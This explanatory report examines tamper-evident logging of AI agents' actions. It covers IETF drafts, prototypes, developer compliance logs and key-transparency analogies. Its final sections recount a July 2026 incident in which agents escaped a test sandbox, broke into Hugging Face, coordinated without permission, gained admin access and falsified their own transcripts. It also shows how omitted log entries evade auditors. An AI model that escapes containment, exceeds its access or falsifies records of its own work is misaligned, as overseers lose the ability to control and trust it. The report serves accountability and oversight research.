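The IETF's site hosts several other individual drafts on agent records. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed these. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) proposes signed receipts that people can verify offline. Its abstract carefully describes them as records of what an agent "was recorded as doing", since the signature doesn't establish what the agent really did. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) defines a common format for conversations, tool calls and reasoning traces from different companies' agents. Both sets of records could go into a SCITT log, but a company would still have to be willing to run that log, and an auditor would have to watch it.

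Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) try to connect these pieces in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. An earlier version, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), proposed using remote attestation, in which a machine provides signed evidence of its own state, to show where a record came from. A SCITT log would then prevent anyone from later denying that the record existed. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for an IETF meeting session, set aside 45 minutes to discuss a charter for this work.

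Research prototypes have tested the cryptography further. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts each event and places commitments on a blockchain, so outsiders can verify the records without trusting the operator. The paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify both "completeness and integrity", but its log contains only the decisions that pass through its own checks. If an agent acted by another route, the action would be missing from the log and the hashes couldn't reveal the gap.

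*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) concerns the narrower problem of whether a signed record of a policy decision survives once the system has acknowledged it. The software, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, has no public log service, gossip or outside witnesses, and the paper calls it a local evidence mechanism. *Right to History* (2026) presents PunkGo, which records agents' actions in a hash tree that, according to Figuera, stays on the owner's machine. This helps someone who runs an agent at home, but not a company affected by an agent on a developer's servers.

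In Figuera's own system, Sello, the service that an agent calls writes the record. It signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and submits it to a public log. Each receipt is 467 bytes, so 10 million a day would take up about 4.7 gigabytes. Creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, but the tests used a simulated log on the same machine and left out network delays. Figuera reports that no services had adopted Sello as of May 2026, and acknowledges that they have little reason to.

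Figuera also compares Sello with seven other receipt systems and concludes that none of them uses receipts signed by the service the agent calls. That conclusion seems too strong, because the same paper describes an open-source project called Signet in which the server signs its responses with its own key. In most of the others, the agent, its platform or software controlled by the operator signs the receipts, so the party being checked produces the evidence.

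### The logs that developers already offer

OpenAI and Anthropic record some agent activity for business customers. OpenAI describes its Compliance Logs Platform as "immutable" and "append-only". Enterprise and Edu customers can download the records into their own security systems. According to OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*, the platform provides files that each cover a fixed period, with a delay of minutes, and in December 2025 it added usage logs for Codex, the company's coding agent.

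OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days and advises customers who need them for longer to download them continuously. Downloading gives customers a partial safeguard, because they can compare their copy with anything OpenAI later provides. But OpenAI's help page describes no signature or published root, so a customer couldn't prove to the hosting company that its copy is OpenAI's original record.

Anthropic's Compliance API provides similar data. The example record in the *Compliance API* documentation shows the time, the type of activity, and the user's email and internet address. For Claude Enterprise customers, the API also returns transcripts from agents such as Claude Code and Cowork. According to *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, these transcripts contain prompts, responses and tool calls, along with verified user identities and timestamps. Together, these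 records cover much of the invented entry for agent-7.

However, the coverage has large gaps. According to *Compliance API 常见问题*, Anthropic's FAQ in Chinese, companies that build on Claude through its ordinary programming interface get administrative events but no prompts or model responses. If one of those companies built the agent that deleted the files, the Compliance API wouldn't show the command. Anthropic's customers can also delete chats, files and projects on demand. A key-directory design could allow these deletions but keep the hashes, as WhatsApp does when a user deletes an account, but neither developer describes doing so.

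Customers can collect some evidence themselves. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes how an administrator can have Cowork stream events to the customer's own server. Cowork sends nothing until someone sets this up. Anthropic doesn't control the resulting copy, but a counterparty can see it only if the customer agrees to share it.

| System | Who runs the log | Who can check it | Status |
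|---|---|---|---|
| Emirdag | An independent custodian | Auditors, regulators, insurers and counterparties with permission | Individual IETF draft |
| Sello (Figuera) | A public log operator, with outside witnesses | The agent's owner | Prototype with no adopters in May 2026 |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | The agent's operator, with commitments on a blockchain | Third parties, for events the operator discloses | Research prototype |
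| *Mandato* | The agent's operator, with outside timestamps | An auditor given the log | Research design |
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 | The agent's operator | Someone given the records and verification keys | Research prototype |
| PunkGo | The agent's owner | The owner | Research prototype |
| OpenAI's compliance logs | OpenAI | Enterprise and Edu customers, who can read but not cryptographically verify them | In use |
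| Anthropic's Compliance API | Anthropic | Business customers, who can read but not cryptographically verify the records | In use, with agent transcripts for Enterprise customers |

The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic reflect their public documentation, so either company could have internal protections that it doesn't describe.

### Apple's log of AI server software

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. An iPhone sends these requests to Apple's servers, where the user can't see what software is running. Apple addresses this problem with an append-only log of the software.

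When Apple builds a new version of the server software, it adds the software's hash to the log. A server then provides signed evidence of the software it is running, which is called attestation. The phone sends its data only if that software is in the log. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's description of this as an "enforceable guarantee", because the phone does the checking. This check can stop the phone from sending data to an unlisted program, whereas an agent log reveals a bad action only after it has happened.

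Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers verify the log's consistency, download each release and run it in a virtual machine. But according to a copy of Apple's text on a ComputerBase forum, Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first. A phone could therefore accept a new version for up to three months before outsiders could examine it.

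Apple also wants to prevent its own staff from bypassing the published software. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out special access for engineers, even during a serious outage, and requires that error logs not undermine users' privacy. These restrictions make sense for a private assistant, but they conflict with the purpose of an agent log, which has to preserve enough detail for someone to investigate later.

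### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp's Private Processing runs AI features such as message summaries on Meta's servers, inside virtual machines designed to hide their contents from Meta. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the app checks the server's software measurements against a third party's ledger before connecting. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Launches Private Processing* (2025) reported that Meta would also publish the software images so researchers could analyse them.

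Cloudflare keeps this ledger and also audits WhatsApp's key directory. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a security review that Meta commissioned, the logs cover server images and hashes of the language model's prompts. The prompts are presumably Meta's standing instructions to the model, not users' messages. Logging the hashes would at least show that Meta had changed the instructions, though not how.

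An audit by Trail of Bits shows how such a log can provide less assurance than it seems to. One high-severity finding was that outsiders couldn't build identical server images from the source code, so researchers couldn't easily confirm that the server ran the code they had reviewed. Another was that the transparency system didn't enforce separate namespaces, which presumably meant that an item logged for one purpose might pass a check meant for another. A lower-severity finding was that one of the log checks might fail silently.

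Both systems log software releases, and a single release may handle millions of requests. If an agent on such a server had deleted the hosting company's files, the log could help identify the program that was running, but it would not record the delete command. A developer could combine the two approaches by publishing the software that writes its agent log and having its servers attest to running it. Outsiders could then check whether that software records every tool call, though they would still need to know whether the agent had any other way to act.

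## Who can tell that an entry is false or missing?

Alice's phone generated her real key, so it can detect a false one in the directory even after every auditor has signed the root. No party can check an agent log as reliably, because the user, the counterparty, the agent and the developer each know only part of what the agent did. If the developer never logs an action, an auditor can't tell from the log that it is missing.

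### What Alice's phone can recognise

Suppose Mallory breaks into Signal's directory and adds her own key under Alice's phone number. The tree grows correctly, so both outside auditors sign the new root, but the next owner check by Alice's app will find a key that doesn't match the one on her phone.

Mallory can try to restore the real key before the app looks. Yen describes two kinds of monitoring that together deal with this. Alice's app looks up her own newest entry, and Bob looks up Alice's entry again after he has started using her key. Assume for illustration that Alice's app checks every Sunday:

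| Day | What happens | What Alice or Bob can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Alice's app checks her entry | Her real key, so no warning |
| Monday | Mallory adds her own key for Alice | Nothing yet |
| Tuesday | Bob looks up Alice and gets Mallory's key | Nothing, because the proof is valid |
| Thursday | Mallory adds an entry that restores the real key | Nothing yet |
| Sunday | Alice's app checks her newest entry | Her real key, so no warning |
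| Monday | Bob looks up Alice again | The key differs from Tuesday's |

Alice's app could catch the attack alone if it checked every entry since its last check, but Yen describes a lookup of only the most recent one. Bob can't identify the attack from his second lookup alone, because Alice's key may have changed when she bought a new phone. He has to ask her whether the key he received on Tuesday was ever hers.

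McMillion divides the work similarly for logs that no outside party follows, so the guarantee there depends on both the owner and her contacts doing their checks.

Recognising a false key is easier than proving that it is false. Under CONIKS's default setting, a user has no cryptographic proof of an attack. Melara and colleagues also note that an operator that accepts a password as authorisation to replace a key can't prove that the user asked for the change. Yadav, Gosain and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Detection of Fake Key Attacks in Secure Messaging*, likewise found that key transparency detects some impersonation attacks without producing proof of them.

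### Where the owner check fails

The owner check may not help if Mallory takes over Alice's whole account, for example by registering Alice's phone number on her own phone. The directory would then list Mallory's key, which is the correct key for that account. Yen notes that key transparency doesn't verify who controls a phone number, so Bob would still have to check with Alice in person or through another channel. An agent log would have the same weakness. If someone stole Emily's password and gave instructions to her agent, the entry would name Emily as the authorising user, even if the developer had honestly recorded what it saw.

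The check also depends on the name or number that people use for the lookup. On Signal, Bob can't automatically verify someone he knows only by username. If Alice changes her phone number and Bob has only the old one, he can't verify her either, although their messages are still encrypted with the right keys. McMillion warns of a more serious problem in services that turn a username into an internal account number and then look up the key under that number. If nothing proves that the account number belongs to Alice, the operator can give Bob the number of an account it controls, along with a valid proof. McMillion considers this equivalent to having no key transparency.

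*One Protocol to Rule Them All?* (2023), a paper on encrypted messaging between different services, attributes the most serious challenges for key directories to the difficulty of telling legitimate key changes from hostile ones. Software can detect a change, but a person has to decide whether it was legitimate. *Secure Messaging Authentication Ceremonies Are Broken* reports that people generally don't compare keys even after a warning that one has changed, so they end up trusting the provider.

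Laboratory studies suggest that many people wouldn't know how to respond to a warning. Yadav and colleagues summarise two in which only 13% and 14% of participants managed to compare keys. A redesigned version of Signal raised the figure to 90% in a later study. Neal (2021), on the website of the encryption project Sequoia PGP, describes a study in which 79% succeeded after instruction beforehand. Participants still took an average of 3.2 minutes to start and another 4.6 to finish, and most didn't really understand what the comparison was for. They thought mainly of impostors, whom a user could expose by asking what they had eaten for dinner the night before. An attacker who intercepts the conversation can pass that question on to the real contact and return the answer.

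Schröder and colleagues report that, of 28 students in Vienna, four accepted the new key without reading the warning and eight never reached the screen for comparing keys. Three guessed that their partner had reinstalled the app, an innocent explanation suggested in the warning.

WhatsApp didn't show key changes by default when Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 of its users. Some participants said they wouldn't know what to do if an automatic check failed. Fischer and colleagues admit that the right advice isn't obvious.

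All of this evidence concerns checks of another person's key. The owner check is easier, because Alice only has to say whether she has just set up a new phone, and she probably knows. She might have to do this once every few years. But an agent may take hundreds of actions a day, and Emily would have to decide whether she wanted each one.

### Who plays Alice for an agent's action?

Under McMillion's draft, a user owns an entry if she starts every change to it or if someone must inform her of every change. Emily starts a task, but the agent chooses the individual actions. The developer could inform her of each one, but then she would depend on the party she is trying to check.

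Emily knows what she asked her agent to do, but that isn't enough to tell whether every entry in its log is true. *Keys in the Clouds* (2018) describes a server that stores people's encryption keys and logs each use. If Emily saw a use in that log that she hadn't made, she would know that someone else had used her key. She can't check an agent's log in the same way, because she expects the agent to do things she didn't specify. An unfamiliar action could be a sensible step, a mistake or the work of an intruder. She could prove some facts about a payment. Her bank statement shows what left her account, and a permission from a separate authorisation server could show which payee and amount she approved. But if the developer has the only copy of her instructions, she can't prove what she typed.

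The counterparty knows what reached its own systems. The hosting company can see that a folder is gone, and its server may have recorded the command and the network address it came from, but the company doesn't know which agent sent the command. If the developer names agent-9 and shows a log for that agent with nothing wrong in it, the company can't check that agent-9 is the right agent, just as a Signal user can't check a contact's key if the provider matches names to keys without proof. The company's own records may not convince others, because it wrote them and has a financial interest in the dispute. It would have better evidence if the agent had signed the command with a key registered to the developer. Some actions also leave nothing for the counterparty to notice, such as copying a folder, since the original is still there.

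An agent running on the developer's machines lacks the independence of Alice's phone, even though the agent chose the action and has the command in its working context. Alice's private key is useful evidence because it stays on her phone, out of the operator's reach. The developer, however, can edit the agent's memory and use any signing key stored on its servers. An attacker can also take over an agent by planting instructions in a document it reads. Figuera argues that the agent's traces are then worthless, because the code that misbehaves also writes the trace.

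The developer knows the most, because it has the model's outputs, the tool calls, the network traffic and the bills from outside services. However, it is also the party under suspicion. It can use published roots to prove that an entry existed by a certain time, but even an honest developer can't use them to prove that nothing else happened.

### A payment that the developer never logs

Emily asks agent-7 to pay a supplier's invoice for €900. The agent misreads it and pays €9,000. The developer notices the error and keeps the payment out of the log:

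| Time | What agent-7 does | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14 | Reads the invoice | 5,301: Read the invoice |
| 10:15 | Pays the supplier €9,000 | None |
| 10:16 | Emails Emily that it has finished | 5,302: Sent an email |

At 10:20 the developer publishes a new root. The auditor recomputes the old root from the unchanged hashes, then adds the new entries and recomputes the new root. Both results match, so the auditor signs. The payment was never hashed, so neither calculation included it. Repeating the test, even with perfect software, would not reveal that the payment is missing.

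If Emily later asks for every payment to this supplier, the developer can send her a valid proof of absence, which a careless reader might take as evidence that the agent never paid the supplier.

In a messaging service that uses CONIKS, Bob's app checks for an inclusion proof before it uses Alice's key. The operator therefore has to log a false key to get Bob's app to accept it, and Alice can then see the entry. Emily's bank doesn't ask for an inclusion proof, so it transfers the money whether or not the developer logged the payment.

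*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines a property, agent non-repudiation, that would rule out the omission. The definition starts with a choice of which actions count, such as tool calls and messages. Every such action must have an entry that fixes which agent performed it, its inputs and outputs, and its place in the session. Neither the agent nor its operator can later alter or deny any of these without detection. The paper lists a hash chain as one way to obtain this property, but a hash chain only protects existing entries and doesn't ensure that the developer writes an entry for every action.

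### An entry that misdescribes the payment

Now suppose the developer logs the payment as €900. The auditor receives only a hash, so it can't see the amount and signs as before. When Emily asks, the developer opens the commitment and shows her an entry for €900. The hashes match, which proves that the developer committed to this amount at 10:20. But Emily can tell that the entry is false, because her bank statement shows €9,000.

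This is better for Emily than an omission, because the developer has signed a specific statement that the bank can contradict. The developer could blame a software fault for either a missing entry or a wrong amount, and sometimes it would be right about the wrong amount. A tool may report that a payment of €900 succeeded when it had sent €9,000, and the developer would honestly log what the tool returned.

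Financial auditors test separately for false and missing entries, and Zhao adapts both tests for agents. To test *occurrence*, an auditor picks an entry in the log and looks for an outside record that confirms it. To test *completeness*, the auditor starts with the outside record and looks for the entry. The missing payment appears on Emily's bank statement, so an auditor who starts there will find it at once, while one who checks entry 5,301 and then 5,302 never will.

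In one of Zhao's invented examples, an email has three records. An authorisation server records a user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logs the email at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway records the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the hash of the attachment match in all three. This is enough to confirm the agent's entry for that email, but to support a claim about a whole month, the auditor also needs evidence that the gateway captured every email sent that month.

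Disproving such a claim takes much less evidence than proving it. If the developer says that its June log is complete, one authenticated payment without an entry contradicts it, even if other records have disappeared. If nothing contradicts the claim but some of the necessary records are missing, Zhao calls it undecidable. Many claims about agent logs will probably be undecidable in this sense.

### Numbering each agent's actions

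Sequence numbers can show that an entry is missing from the middle of a log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that moves decisions about an agent's tool calls to a separate machine, gives each decision a number and the hash of the previous decision. A checking program reports whether a number is missing, a link is broken or someone has altered a row. A person with full access to the database could still rewrite and renumber everything, and only a hash stored elsewhere, such as a published root, would reveal this.

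In the payment example, the developer's software assigns a number when it writes an entry, so the unlogged payment never receives one. The invoice is entry 5,301 and the email is entry 5,302, so the sequence has no gap and the developer doesn't have to renumber anything.

An action's log number would be more useful if the agent sent it with the payment. If the developer then logged action 5,302 as an email, the bank would have a conflicting record of a payment marked "agent-7, action 5,302". The developer could avoid this conflict by sending the payment without a number or from an agent that isn't in the log. Banks would have to refuse unnumbered payments to prevent this.

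Numbering also can't expose a missing entry at the end of a sequence. If the payment is the last thing agent-7 does and its entry is left out, no later entry will show a gap. A developer could publish a closing entry each day with every agent's last number. This entry could also be false, but it would be a signed statement that someone could later disprove.

### Receipts from the other side

In Figuera's system, the bank would sign a receipt for the payment. The receipt contains the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of the request and the response. The agent never holds the bank's signing key, so neither it nor the developer can forge or alter the receipt.

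Emily can use the receipt to test both versions of the payment. If the developer left it out, she has a receipt from the bank and no matching entry. If the developer logged €900, she can hash the request in the opened entry and compare the result with the bank's hash:

H("pay €900") ≠ H("pay €9,000")

This works only if the bank and the developer write requests in exactly the same format, because an extra space would also change the hash.

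Receipts are the best of these remedies at catching a false entry, since they come from a party that saw the action and doesn't answer to the developer. But Figuera acknowledges that they can't reveal an action that produced no receipt. An agent could use only services that don't issue them, or do damage without calling a service. Emily also can't tell whether she has all the receipts by checking the ones she found, because those would still be valid if the bank had failed to publish another.

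A counterparty can lie too. A supplier that wanted more money could sign a receipt for an order that the agent never placed. If every service the agent uses colludes with the developer, Figuera's system can't detect what they invent together. Using many independent services makes this less likely, but most have no reason to issue receipts. The hosting company has a reason to want evidence after losing its files, but it would have had to install the software beforehand.

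### A gateway outside the developer's control

A gateway is a checkpoint that an agent's outgoing actions must pass through, so it can record the payment without the bank's help. How well this remedy works depends on who runs the gateway and whether the agent can bypass it.

In Zhao's example, every external email has to pass through the firm's mail gateway, so the gateway's delivery log can show which emails the agent left out of its own log. Zhao also recommends recording which program sent each email, because otherwise an auditor who finds an unlogged email can't tell whether an agent or an employee sent it. But the firm's IT department supplies the gateway's log, so the log is independent of the agent but not of the firm. A firm that wanted to hide an email could alter both logs.

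The same limitation affects the commercial products in Figuera's comparison whose receipts come from the operator's own gateway. One of them, Pipelock, distinguishes operator-run gateways from independently run ones, but had shipped only the operator-run version when Figuera wrote in May 2026. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for recording agents' actions and human approvals, says that an append-only log in the operator's own systems may show tampering but doesn't remove the need to trust the operator.

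The log can also miss actions that bypass the gateway. If agent-7 finds the bank's password in a file and opens its own connection, the gateway won't record it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes infrastructure that writes an entry to an append-only store before it allows an action to run, and concludes that the record is "complete" because no executed action lacks evidence. This follows only for actions that go through the infrastructure.

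The gateway is much harder to avoid if it holds the passwords and keys. A tool server could do this under a design like *aiAuthZ*, where the agent's software holds no keys. Agent-7 could then ask for a payment but couldn't make one itself. An independent company could run such a gateway for bank payments, which go through a few well-defined channels. Running one would be harder for an agent that can write and run its own programs on an internet-connected machine, and nearly impossible for actions inside the developer's own network. The company would also see a lot of confidential business, and its outages would stop the agent from working.

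### Hardware that logs before it acts

Attested hardware could do the gateway's job on the developer's own premises. *Keys in the Clouds* used Intel SGX, a feature of some processors that runs a program in a protected area and can prove to outsiders which program is running. The program holds the user's keys. Before using a key, it logs the time, the key, the type of operation, the input and the output. The user can request the entries for any period.

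For agent-7, the protected program would hold the key that authorises bank payments. When the agent requested a payment, the program would write the entry, wait for confirmation from an outside log and then sign the payment. If the bank accepts only payments signed with that key, no payment can go through without an entry. This is a stronger guarantee than sequence numbers provide, because the same program writes the entry and signs the payment.

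However, the guarantee covers only what that key can do. The developer could register a second key with the bank and use it for payments it wanted to hide, unless the bank agreed to accept only attested keys. Reading files and running commands may not require any key that the program holds. The developer also physically controls the machine, so everyone else has to trust that the hardware can resist tampering by its owner and that the manufacturer hasn't made a mistake.

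The hardware can't confirm the reason for an action, either. It would record a payment of €9,000 accurately, because the amount is in the request it signs. If the agent added the note "approved by Emily", the program would record that too, whether or not it was true. A program that required a signed permission from Emily's device could check the approval, but then she would have to approve each payment.

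### What random checks can catch

None of these remedies covers every action, so it is tempting to rely on the odds. Suppose an outside record exists for 5% of an agent's actions and someone compares it with the log. If the developer omits 20 actions at random, the probability that it gets away with all of them is:

(1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.36

The chance of catching at least one omission is therefore about 64%, and it rises to more than 95% after 59 omissions. A modest amount of checking seems to make repeated cheating risky.

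But a dishonest developer wouldn't omit actions at random. It knows that the bank has a record of a payment, and that probably nobody outside has a record of a command on its own test server. If it omits only actions with no outside record, its risk of detection is zero, however many it omits.

More checking helps only with actions that leave an outside record. Suppose 40% of actions leave one and someone checks one in eight of those records, which gives the same 5% chance of catching a random omission. Checking every record would cut the chance that 20 random omissions all escape from 36% to 0.6^20, or about one in 27,000. But the developer could still safely omit any of the 60% of actions that leave no record. Only new outside records, from receipts, gateways or attested hardware, can reduce that share.

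Many actions in the 60% will be harmless, such as reading a manual or drafting a reply. Others could matter a great deal to a regulator, but nobody outside the developer would see them. For example, an agent might copy customer data from one of the developer's servers to another, or switch off a safeguard on the system it runs on.

The developer may also misjudge which actions left a record. Harm to someone else's system is especially likely to leave one, because the victim has a reason to investigate. The hosting company knows that its files are gone, even if its only evidence is a network address in an old server log. The general figure of 5% is therefore not very informative for a single serious incident, where the odds depend on what that counterparty saved and whether it asks.

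### Why a committed log still helps

Publishing roots helps even if the developer can leave things out, because the developer has to choose its story before it knows what evidence others have. When agent-7 deleted the hosting company's files at 14:03 on 4 May, the developer had seven minutes until the next root to log the deletion, describe it falsely or leave it out.

Without published roots, the developer could have waited until the company complained on 16 May, asked what evidence the company had, and then written an entry to fit. If the company could show a connection but not the command, the entry might say that the agent had only listed the folder's contents. Once outsiders have the roots, the developer can't insert such an entry under 4 May. If it left the connection out, it has to explain why, and blaming a logging failure becomes less believable if the software fails again when a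 missing entry would help the developer.

An honest developer benefits as well. Suppose its log shows that the agent connected to the server but only read a file. The developer committed to that entry 12 days before the complaint, so the company can't claim that the developer invented it in response. The entry could still be false, but only if the developer lied before anyone accused it.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) found that only two of the approaches it surveyed protected their records cryptographically or made tampering evident. With the others, someone could change a record after an incident and it would still look complete.

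A developer could weaken the commitment by writing vague entries, such as "Ran a maintenance command", which would fit both a deletion and a routine check. The developer could also refuse to open an entry, or delete its contents and keep only the hash. Requiring the exact command would make it harder to write vague entries, and a minimum storage period would make it harder to delete contents, provided that someone enforces both rules.

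Fischer and colleagues argue that the possibility of a check deters WhatsApp from handing out false keys, even if hardly anyone runs one. A committed agent log can deter a developer in the same way, but only if someone else may have records that would expose a false or missing entry. For example, a developer that wanted to leave a deletion by its agent out of the log would have to guess whether the hosting company had kept its server logs.

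## What have outsiders established from developers' own records of agent incidents?

Outside investigators have reconstructed one major incident from a developer's own records. They identified the AI models involved, estimated how many agents took part and put the main events in order. But the developer set the period they could study, selected the records they saw and could remove confidential material from their report.

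In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated without permission and in some cases falsified records of their own actions. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had records of what their agents did, but neither recognised the intrusions when they happened.

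### What Hugging Face found on its own

Hugging Face detected the attack without OpenAI's help. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI-assisted detection system was the first to flag it. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible.

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline from Hugging Face, which recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions between 9 and 13 July. It took them from logs on a machine the agents had used to run code. Hugging Face could therefore study the attack in detail before any outsider had seen OpenAI's records.

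Hugging Face could only infer the agents' motive, and believed they were trying to steal the test's solutions. The developer's records contained more evidence because they included the agents' reasoning. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, jointly examined those records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. This finding is tentative because an AI model sorted the motives and the investigators didn't have time to check its work carefully.

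The two companies connected their investigations almost by accident. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July and asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same online storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI learned it was responsible.

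The match is strong evidence because Hugging Face had replaced the credentials before OpenAI contacted it about them. Wijk and colleagues also found that OpenAI's transcripts indicate the agents lost access on 13 July, the day Hugging Face reported cutting off the attackers. The investigators didn't assess how far the agents had got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) announced that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to validate its account of the agents' actions in both companies' networks, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI as an expert assisting its lawyers.

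### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their main source was a set of transcripts, each of which recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. They also received a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, with more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice, because the first sets of transcripts were too incomplete:

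| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Searches for signs of the intrusion |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The same set |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The earlier set, plus agents that a simple search linked to the message board |

To find out how much they were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI later traced six of the 15, ran a larger test and estimated that the set of 285 covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

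The investigators used the final set of transcripts to trace 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a likely author. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but the set contained only a little over 90% of that activity because many transcripts had gaps.

This resembles Zhao's test for completeness. Both records came from OpenAI, so the test could reveal a poor selection of transcripts but would miss events that a developer had removed from both. It would also miss agents that never used the board.

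Because transcripts were missing, the investigators mistook an agent's name, which recurred on the board, for the name of a project phase. They learned what it was on their third visit, and only then discovered that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts.

### What OpenAI kept out of reach

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The date limit excluded the agents' unauthorised communication during training, which had begun by May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigation's scope also excluded any attacks on other organisations for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face.

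The investigators couldn't access OpenAI's infrastructure directly, so they had to request each dataset. They couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report. A private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they considered whether a critical report might discourage other developers from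 inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their editing decisions.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have full editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. The criticism of the terms is fair, but OpenAI supplied more data when the investigators pointed out gaps, and the investigators describe its staff as forthcoming.

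Time was another constraint. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. Six days were too few to answer either question, and both were out of scope.

The investigators also couldn't read most of the material themselves. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so they had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search and summarize them. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. It made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript. They saw no sign that it had lied but weren't confident they would have noticed.

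### Gaps and false entries

OpenAI's systems hadn't kept a complete record of the agents' activity. When an agent's working environment crashed and reset, the transcript lost the most recent actions. The investigators estimate that this erased the record of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the message board. Other transcripts stopped early for unknown reasons.

The transcripts also lacked a timestamp for each action. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions so the investigators could test this method. Emirdag's draft would avoid the problem by requiring a time in every entry.

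At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained false records of what an agent had done or what result it had received. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

The two reports seem to disagree about whether agents have altered the logs used to check them. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its automated graders and monitors "ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given them, and believed a grader would probably have used similar transcripts. The reports may describe different logs. The disagreement matters because OpenAI also relies on its monitors to catch misbehaving agents.

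### Would published roots have changed the findings?

OpenAI assured the investigators that it hadn't redacted the transcripts, and they saw no evidence that it had. If OpenAI had published a root of its agent log every few minutes in July, the investigators could have tested that assurance by checking each transcript against the roots. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators initially received transcripts from about 80. Daily closing entries with every agent's last sequence number would also have exposed gaps in that selection on the first visit.

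Roots would have been especially useful for the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it and could have changed or deleted old messages. The investigators thought this unlikely but couldn't exclude it, and they had no transcripts from those days. A root covering the board on 13 July would have let them check whether anyone had later altered the messages posted by then. OpenAI would have had no reason to log the board itself, since it didn't intend the board to exist. But the agents posted through recorded actions, so a complete agent log would have covered most messages indirectly.

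The agents' access also means that a log needs protection from the agents it records. Schneier and Kelsey considered a machine taken over by an outside attacker, but in July the threat came from software OpenAI itself was running. A root held by another company would help against both this threat and a dishonest developer, provided the agents couldn't reach that company's copy.

The falsified entries would have gone undetected unless someone had compared them with a record of the real actions, such as Hugging Face's. Roots also wouldn't have prevented the gaps caused by resets. Sending each entry to an outside custodian within five minutes, as Emirdag proposes, would probably have preserved the record of most of the lost activity.

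OpenAI could also have published roots for the whole summer and still refused to open the entries from before 26 June or after 13 July. Investigators would then have known that the records existed, but not what was in them.

### Alerts before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the same kind of cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that someone or something had taken over an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

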